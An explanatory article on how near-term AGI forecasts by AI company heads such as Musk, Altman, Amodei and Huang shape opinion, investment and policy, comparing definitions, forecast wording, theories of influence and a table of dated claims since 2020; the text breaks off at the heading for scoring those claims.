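# How confident near-term AGI predictions affect public opinion, investment and policy

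## What a near-term AGI claim is and whom it can influence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. A near-term AGI claim is a public statement that AGI, or an equivalent, will or may arrive within about five years. Heads of the largest AI companies have made many such statements, some directly to governments.

Anthropic (2025), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, made one such claim in a letter to the White House on 6 March 2025, after the administration asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. The company wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. On the next page it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It asked the government to test AI models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, aim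 for 50 extra gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and look through federal workflows for places to use AI.

The two sentences differ in strength, and a third version differs from both. On the web page that summarises the letter, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the forecast to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But in that essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might also take much longer. Anthropic's summary thus presented as an expectation what Amodei had described as a possibility. Determining how the claim affected readers therefore requires knowing which version they read.

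### Where different speakers put the threshold

Mark Gubrud, a graduate student, used the term AGI in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to colleagues who wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem. The term was then a label for a research ambition. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes what happened when companies began to treat it as a milestone instead.

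OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI instead as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 that a system should at least match the median adult on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. That same month, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, how long it would take until AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable forever.

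Whether the best models of that month counted as AGI depended on the test. They were AGI on Huang's reading of Fridman's test. They were not AGI on the DeepMind test, because they trailed ordinary people at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. They were far from AGI on the contract's test, because OpenAI was still losing money. Nobody in this comparison disagrees about what the models could do. Huang himself, later in the same podcast, put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. Verdicts on particular models become outdated within months, but the gap between the definitions remains.

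Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead. In his 2024 essay, he defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working at a computer, can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and can direct laboratory equipment and robots. The developer must also be able to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. This standard is much higher than the one Legg now uses for AGI, which requires an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

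The threshold also varies slightly between Anthropic's documents. The letter to the White House described ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners, and its list of properties left out the millions of fast copies. By August 2026, Anthropic's website said the company expected systems smarter than Nobel winners in "many" fields within the next few years, where Amodei's essay had said "most". These differences may only be a copywriter's choices, but they matter for resolution, the judgement after the deadline of whether a prediction came true as worded, because a model could meet the website's description without meeting the essay's.

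Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Most researchers treat it as a separate milestone that comes after AGI, though Kahn notes that the two blur together in popular discussion. What Amodei calls "powerful AI" falls somewhere between them.

Speakers may also have different stages in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Amodei similarly writes, in a footnote to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*,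 that AI more capable than everyone may be one or two years away, while many of its effects on society take a few years longer.

Wording alone can shift a predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

### Which statements can fail

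The riskiest AGI forecast is that it will arrive by a certain date, because the date can pass without it. Elon Musk wrote on 31 August 2026 that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of the next year. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares this with Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus is a longstanding critic of such forecasts, but he quotes the wording in full. The quotation shows that even a claim that sounds flat can include a "guess" and a "probably" that others leave out when they repeat it. A headline can also be more certain than the text below it. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) has "will" in the headline and "may" in its one-line description.

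"AGI could arrive as early as 2026" is a much safer claim. If 2026 ends without AGI, the speaker can fairly reply that it could have come and didn't. No date can prove the claim false, particularly when the speaker adds, as Amodei did, that AGI might take much longer. A person who says "could" about 2026 presumably still puts the chance above one in a thousand, but the listener has to guess how far above. In the 2026 essay, Amodei narrowed this down somewhat, to "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one or two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. A reader could begin to hold him to the second estimate.

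A probability by a date is more informative, but a single one is almost as hard to refute. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2030 and it fails to arrive, the forecaster had still given that outcome a 30% chance. A long run of such forecasts can be tested, because about seventy of every hundred events rated at 70% should happen. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so confident forecasts improve the average score only for people who are usually right. Sarma and colleagues point out that, for AGI, forecasters have hardly any resolved forecasts to score.

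A company can also claim to know how to build AGI without saying when it will. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The claim would be wrong if OpenAI's approach stalled, but Altman gave no deadline for judging that, and the word "traditionally" leaves room to argue over what counts as AGI. Around the same time he told a Bloomberg interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". To a listener, the claim still works much like a prediction that AGI is near, because a company that knows how to build something will presumably build it soon.

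Huang's statement that "we've achieved AGI" is about the present, so it fits none of these kinds. Anyone can check it immediately once they have settled on a test.

A single honest forecaster can produce several different-sounding dates from one set of beliefs. Suppose she spreads her probability like this:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
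| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 26% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

She can truthfully tell one journalist that AGI could come as early as 2027, another that 2028 is the most likely year (her mode), and a third that there is an even chance of it by 2031 (her median). If the second journalist writes "expert expects AGI in 2028", readers will not learn that she sees a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. Her mode is earlier than her median because her probabilities have a long tail of late dates, with no room for an equally long tail of early ones.

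### The speakers, and promises against warnings

Five people account for most of the claims that reach a wide audience, and each has money or position riding on the answer.

- Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with the other laboratories for customers and capital.
- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and does not expect to break even until 2030. It needs investors who believe in what comes later.
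- Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which sells Claude to large companies, government agencies and consumers.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when, as Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported, he gave up the post of chief executive. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).
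- Jensen Huang founded and runs Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry uses to train and run its models. He gains whichever laboratory gets there first, provided they all keep buying.

The same forecast of near-term AGI can be presented as a promise, to encourage people to invest, buy or build, or as a warning, to encourage them to prepare or to restrain someone. Amodei's 2024 essay is about what could go right with powerful AI, for example in medicine and economic development, while his 2026 essay is about what could go wrong, from AI systems with hostile goals to mass unemployment. He used the same definition of powerful AI in both essays, and each time said it could be a year or two away. He wrote in the 2026 essay that he wanted "to jolt people awake", and had explained in the 2024 essay that he usually says little about AI's benefits because AI companies that talk about them can come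 off like propagandists.

Listeners may not keep the two apart. Fortune (2026) described the second essay as an appeal to both US policymakers and industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's warning alongside the news that Anthropic's latest model and coding tools were the talk of Silicon Valley and of American executives. A reader could finish that article both frightened of the technology and keen to buy it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks some companies intend this. He told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that presenting a technology as so dangerous that only its makers can handle it makes everyone else dependent on them. In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a more innocent explanation, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely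 to work at the companies developing them. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows whether the forecasts are right.

The labels "warning" and "promise" do little to classify the letter to the White House. It asks for federal testing of models, which fits a warning, and for 50 gigawatts of power, which fits a promise. Its request for export controls fits either, since they slow a rival country's AI and also protect the lead of American companies.

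### Three audiences, and why influence is hard to show

Near-term AGI claims reach the public, investors and officials, often through the same interview. Members of the public may come to expect AGI sooner, worry about it, and vote or plan careers accordingly. Investors may move their money, and companies may change how many data centres they build. Officials may write rules or decide not to.

Showing that a near-term AGI claim influenced its audience requires some idea of what the audience would have done had AI advanced just as fast and nobody had put a date on AGI. It isn't enough that the claim came before a change in public opinion, investment or policy, since such claims are easy to find. For example, Barfield wrote that predictions like Altman's and Amodei's "help justify" hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing and energy. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate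 what the companies would have spent if neither man had made a prediction.

The weeks around Amodei's second essay show how hard it is to isolate one essay's effect on public opinion. He published it on 26 January 2026. Late that month Moltbook, a social network used by more than a million AI agents, went viral, and then security researchers found its databases exposed. On 5 February Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within minutes of each other. If a mid-February poll had found Americans more worried about AI than at New Year, nobody could have told from the poll alone whether the cause was the essay, the agents or the new models, even though the essay came first.

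Waiting for a quieter month would not entirely solve this, because the speakers see the technology before the public does. Amodei wrote that his sense of urgency came partly from how the next few months of models were shaping up inside Anthropic. If those models impress people when they are released, the earlier claim will seem to have caused a reaction that the models would have produced anyway.

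AI companies also lobby officials. Anthropic's letter combined a forecast, an argument about China and a list of requests. The White House had invited the letter, which came about six weeks after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 alarmed Washington, so officials were already interested in AI before Anthropic made this particular claim. Some of the requests don't depend on the forecast date. Amodei wrote in 2026 that he would oppose selling advanced chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, and an official could agree with him while thinking the 2027 forecast absurd. Forecasts can also fail to influence officials. In the same essay, Amodei complained that US policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and what he called judicious regulation.

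In 2024, RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to an imagined arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This makes it plausible that dates and definitions affect decisions. But if participants already held those beliefs before the exercises, those who expected AGI soon may also have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their recommendations.

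Researchers have a few imperfect ways to measure a forecast's influence. They can give randomly chosen people different forecasts and compare their answers, which isolates the effect of the text, but only on survey answers. They can also compare market prices just before and after a dated statement, which works if nothing else important happened in between. For officials, the best evidence is usually a speech or document that cites a forecast as a reason for a decision. This proves that the forecast reached the official, but not whether it influenced the decision or only the wording used to explain it.

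## Theories of how confident forecasts change behaviour

Sociologists, economists and psychologists have proposed different ways a confident forecast could change what people do. Some of these theories contradict each other, so surveys, prices and policy records can provide evidence against at least one of them.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists of expectations study what a forecast about a technology does before anyone knows whether it is true. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) argued that promises turn into requirements, because once enough people expect a technology, those who promised it have to work on it. Van Lente traced this in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project, and in the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. *The sociology of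 expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues, 2006) described a loop that can follow. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises the loop as a promise attracting money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he revised in 1975 to every two years. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* how such a forecast could organise an industry. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, which different companies have to prepare long in advance without seeing all of each other's plans. Moore's law gave them all the same target, which the industry wrote into a shared technology roadmap. Even chief executives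 felt bound by it, because they believed that their suppliers and competitors were too.

Moore designed his law partly to sell chips and beat other firms, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law to those companies. Moore came to think that the law almost drove the industry, according to a remark quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

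It is much less clear how much Moore's law contributed to the progress. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the trend was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up. Mollick (2006) found the law's reputation as the premier self-fulfilling prophecy hard to reconcile with its actual performance. Mody also points out that people kept reformulating the law to keep it accurate. Such revisions would make a forecast look self-fulfilling even if it had no effect.

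Shared belief can also attract investment without delivering the technology. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people who had worked on transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996, and drug companies invested heavily. The regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was expecting whole organs and not brain cells. Researchers then found that the immune system had more barriers than the one they had learned to overcome. Surgeons did not put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient until January 2022.

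Like chipmaking under Moore's law, AI development depends on investments planned years ahead, such as data centres and power supplies. A belief that AGI will arrive by 2027 could therefore attract funding that brings it closer. But chipmakers had a target they could measure by counting components, while AI companies don't agree on what they are aiming for.

### Deep hype and the uses of vagueness

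Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), a critic of the industry, thinks this vagueness helps it keep raising money. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, he defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, which leaves so much uncertain that nobody can check the promises now. He finds nine arenas of uncertainty, four about AGI itself and five about its consequences.

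| Arena | What is uncertain | One of his examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI don't define "general purpose" |
| Application | What people would use AGI for | Hassabis hopes for cures for diseases and new energy sources |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Altman wrote in 2024 of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence |
| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |
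| Governance | Who should control it, and how | Altman and Gary Marcus disagreed before the US Senate in 2023 about how close the dangers were |
| Economic | What happens to jobs and prices | Altman expects many goods to become far cheaper |
| Geopolitical | Which country would gain | Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, draws support from talk of a race with China |
| Existential | Whether humanity would flourish or die out | Some proponents foresee indefinite lifespans, others extinction |
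| Ethical | What people should sacrifice for it now | The investor Marc Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cost lives |

Ordinary hype, on this account, relies on making an opportunity seem short-lived. Investors hurry in and are often disappointed. Failure is hard to recover from when the product is narrow, such as a new insulin, but promoters of a vaguer technology can change the product, the date or the definition and carry on. Investors with quite different hopes for AGI can all back it, and no particular event forces them to conclude that it has failed. Its promoters can describe it as close enough to justify spending now, yet far enough away that they needn't deliver soon. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, a record for a private technology start-up, even though there was no consensus on what AGI is.

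His evidence is a reading of selected statements by prominent people. He has no data on what investors read or believed, and doesn't look for equally vague technologies that failed to raise money. He writes that AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, but never compares the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds, which would have been a fair test. He also grants that ChatGPT's success made AGI more believable, and investors may simply have wanted a share of that success. He places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but the letter had appeared in March. His description of AGI as "almost entirely speculative" was arguable in 2025 but is harder to defend after the progress of 2026.

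Barkett compared Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found that both present AGI as the next step in human history, and that the risks they acknowledge don't change this conclusion. He notes that this kind of reading can't establish whether the essays persuaded their audiences.

Deep hype also explains open-ended claims such as "as early as 2026" much better than it explains Musk's forecasts for the end of next year, because it doesn't account for why he would risk naming a date.

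### What an interested speaker's word is worth

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that are free to make and don't bind anyone. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when such statements are informative. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally prefers the demanding job when she is able and the easy one when she isn't, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing. If she wants to exaggerate only somewhat, what she says can still give the employer a rough idea of her ability.

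A company head who needs capital may be in the second position, at least when addressing investors. A listener usually can't tell which kind of speaker this is. Suppose the chance that AGI is near is 20%. Half of speakers are honest and know the answer, so they say "soon" only if AGI is near. The other half always say "soon". Then:

P(near, given "soon") = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

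In 100 such cases, the listener hears "soon" in all 20 where AGI is near and in 40 of the 80 where it isn't, so "soon" is true in 20 of the 60 cases where the listener hears it. It deserves some weight, but much less than if every speaker were honest, because then "soon" would always be true. "Not soon" would always be true even in the mixed group, because only honest speakers say it.

Agreement among speakers may be weaker evidence than it seems. If each of five speakers is honest or dishonest independently of the others, and all five say "soon", the chance that they are right rises to 89%. If they share an incentive, so that either all five are honest or none is, the chance stays at 33%. The heads of competing AI companies probably fall between these two cases.

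Real listeners may not make this calculation. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than the theory predicts, and also question each other less. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) briefly reviews later experiments, which found that some listeners gave biased messages too much weight and others discounted them too heavily.

Not every statement about AGI is cheap, either. A company that signs a long contract for electricity will lose money if demand for its AI doesn't grow, so the contract is better evidence of what its managers believe than an interview is. (It is still imperfect evidence, because much of the money may belong to investors, and the company could profit from AI that falls well short of AGI.)

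The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that presenting AGI as always about to arrive sustains investment in the computing power on which the largest companies depend. These companies do have that incentive, but the institute overstates its case when it says they constantly put AGI "months or weeks away", since the Altman post it cites gives no deadline.

A speaker can benefit from a claim and still believe it, just as a surgeon may earn a fee from an operation and still believe that the patient needs it. Some AI company heads have asked for rules that would bind their own firms. Altman proposed at the 2023 Senate hearing that the government license the most capable models, and Anthropic asked for federal testing in its letter to the White House. This is some evidence of sincerity, though a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival.

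Insiders may also know more, since they see new models first. But Brown and Michael draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that people who produce knowledge are often less certain of it than those who use it, because they have watched experiments go wrong. Scientists sound much more certain when they act as entrepreneurs, and if their promises fail, investors, patients and the public usually bear the loss. The head of an AI company sees the models early but also has an entrepreneur's reason to sound certain. Anonymous forecasts from the company's researchers would be more useful.

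Both sides of this argument tend to overestimate how much a forecaster's sincerity matters. Suppose Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that AI companies attract optimists, and that these optimists would sincerely believe AGI was near whether or not it was. Listeners would then learn no more from their saying "soon" than from a sales pitch. A forecast is informative only if the forecaster would have said something else had the evidence been different. One way to check is to see whether the forecaster's dates move later when progress disappoints.

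### Dates that feel close

According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms, so the date in a forecast matters whoever gives it. In a 1998 experiment summarised in *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to imagine doing various things either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined moving into a new apartment next year were more likely to think of it as "starting a new life", while those who imagined moving tomorrow were more likely to think of it as packing and carrying boxes.

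By this theory, someone who expects AGI in 2070 would think about it abstractly, as "progress", while someone who expects it in 2028 would think about practical matters such as next year's rent. Shorter timelines should therefore raise concern. In the theory, unlikely events also feel distant, so a confident near-term forecast should make AGI feel closer both because the date is near and because the event seems likely.

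The theory needs the extra assumption that thinking about AGI concretely makes people more concerned. But human extinction is an abstract idea that frightens people, and a concrete picture of AGI might be of a helpful assistant. People also have a simpler reason to worry more about AGI in 2028 than in 2070, which is that they expect to be working in 2028. Even if earlier dates raise concern, researchers would have to measure how concretely people were thinking before crediting this theory.

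The original effect may be very small. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the tomorrow-or-next-year experiment with 2,941 people in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), as part of a project covering 27 countries and regions. The two groups differed by 0.08 standard deviations, against 0.92 in the original. With a gap of 0.08, a random person from the "next year" group would answer more abstractly than one from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% for a gap of 0.92 and 50% by chance. A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the smaller effect to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Even if the reply is right, an effect this easy to lose in a questionnaire may not persist when people are following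 a lot of other news.

### What to look for

| Theory | Surveys | Markets and company spending | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sociology of expectations | People who come to expect AGI soon change their career plans or investments | Companies spend ahead of revenue and cite each other's timelines | Officials treat the forecast as a race they have to enter |
| Deep hype | Belief in AGI survives missed dates | Funding survives them too, and vague promises attract money for longer than precise ones | Officials accept the companies' picture of the future and neglect present harms |
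| Cheap talk | A forecast persuades people less when the speaker profits from it | Prices hardly move when a known optimist repeats a forecast, and move more when a known sceptic changes sides | Officials seek independent tests and second opinions |
| Construal level theory | Earlier dates produce more concrete thoughts and more concern, whoever is speaking | No clear expectation | Near dates lead to specific measures, distant ones to general principles |

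Surveys can best distinguish cheap talk from construal level theory, because researchers can vary the speaker and the predicted date independently. Market evidence is harder to interpret. If a share price stays flat after a chief executive's forecast, it could mean that traders ignored the forecast or that they already believed it. Continued funding after a missed date is consistent with deep hype, but also with investors seeing the models improve and deciding that AGI was just late.

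Several theories can explain the same policy decision, such as an official ordering more power stations after hearing that AGI will arrive in 2027. An official who pays an independent laboratory to test the AI models before ordering the power stations is at least treating the forecast as a claim that could be wrong.

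## How dated AGI claims turned out

### The record before 2020

Computer scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and those dates have kept passing without it. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the most famous early prediction, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. No such machine existed in 1980 or 1985, when the twenty years would have run out. Muehlhauser also notes that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face jobs, so Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at every job, as long as the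 machines' lead is smaller there. Simon was explaining why people would still have work, and his explanation doesn't really narrow his claim about what machines could do.

Another often-repeated quotation is probably not genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. It would be able to "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in a 1997 interview he called the quotation "made up". His denial is credible because Darrach got other details wrong, misspelling the robot's name and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also described the robot rolling from room to room, though one of the scientists there said they had never demonstrated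 anything for him. A fairer example of Minsky's optimism is his 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Simon's chess prediction was a late hit, meaning that it missed its deadline but came true afterwards. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. Other pioneers became more careful. By 1981 Minsky was quoting John McCarthy's estimate that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years", a range so wide that nobody could prove it wrong for centuries.

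Simon is the one people quote, but optimists like him weren't typical even then. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% expected it to take more than 50. The 42% were right.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 experts' predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts' predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation for this pattern is that about twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far away for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their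 career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to", a 2012 paper based on a collection of past forecasts, concluded that experts had shown no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and AGI forecasters almost never do. But the collection isn't a fair sample of expert opinion. Luke Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of it came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

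The failed dates are also weak evidence that the forecasters were bad. Every forecast with a date earlier than AGI's arrival will fail, even one that is wrong by only a month, so a long run of misses is to be expected even from good forecasters.

### Twelve claims since 2020

Recent forecasters have mostly predicted AGI within one to five years rather than twenty, so some of their deadlines have already passed. The exact wording of their claims matters, and most of it is on record. Musk made his 2020 claim in an interview with the columnist Maureen Dowd, which appears in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk*. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that he made his 2022 claim in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) gives the wording of his April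 2024 claim, which he made in a livestreamed interview with Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

Altman's 2024 claim comes from a blog post that Fortune (2024) quoted. His two claims of January 2025 come from another post, which TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) quoted at length. Amodei made his forecasts about code in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

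| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | What would count | State on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now" | July 2025 | He gave no test | Missed |
| Musk, May 2022 | AGI most likely here by 2029 | 2029 | He gave no test | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | He gave no test | Missed |
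| Altman, September 2024 | "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", but it might take longer | None | Superintelligence, with no test | Cannot fail |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer | None | His definition of powerful AI | Cannot fail |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | None | AGI as "traditionally understood" | No date to judge it by |
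| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | He gave no measure of "materially" | Missed in 2025, true of some companies in 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" (letter); it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (web summary) | January 2029; early 2027 | Ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners | Open |
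| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | He didn't say whose code | Missed for code in general, reached at Anthropic about a month late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI perhaps writing essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | He didn't say whose code | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might be much further off | None | Same definition as in 2024 | Cannot fail |
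| Musk, August 2026 | AI "able to do anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Everything that "doesn't require shaping atoms" | Open |

Musk's dates have moved in both directions. His forecast was less than five years in 2020, about seven in 2022, less than two in April 2024, and sixteen months in August 2026. In 2024 he said that chip shortages were easing, which is a reason to expect AI sooner, but Morris notes that he was also asking investors for billions of dollars for xAI. Marcus describes the latest forecast as the 2024 one with the date quietly pushed back from 2025 to 2027. He is right about the date, but the target has also changed, from AI smarter than any one human to AI that can do "anything digital". A model could meet the first standard and still be bad at editing films, which the second includes. The mathematician I. J. Good also moved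 his date, but he became less certain as he did so. In 1962 he guessed that machine intelligence would explode in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Since Musk hadn't said what would count as AGI by 2029, Marcus proposed a test and offered to bet $100,000 on it. Others raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk didn't reply. To pass, an AI must do at least three of these five things:

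- explain accurately what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Putting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check looked remote for AI in 2022 and no longer does. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Cooking is still a long way off for AI. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026).

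Some failed predictions are inaccurate paraphrases of what someone said. In a post that gave no date for AGI, Altman put a sentence about AGI next to a dated one about agents. TechRadar's headline therefore had him predicting AGI in 2025, and it also equated AGI with superintelligence. Musk guessed in an interview that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, and Morris reported this as AI being smarter than every human on earth.

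Altman's forecast covered both the use of AI agents and a material effect on companies' output. Companies did start using agents in 2025, but AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks the forecast as missed. Better evidence of an effect on output came in 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and found that the number of code changes per developer did double. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). A 30% rise in releases is still material, so the forecast seems to have come true late for software companies, though not for companies in general.

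Whether Amodei's 90% forecast came true depends almost entirely on whose code he meant. If he meant all code, it failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) cites later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies. But at the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, about a month after his six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic. He was judging his own forecast, and counting the lines a model typed leaves out the work of the engineers who planned and corrected them. Other companies took longer. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. Most companies don't publish a figure, so nobody can say when, or whether, AI passed 90% across the industry.

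### Scoring the twelve

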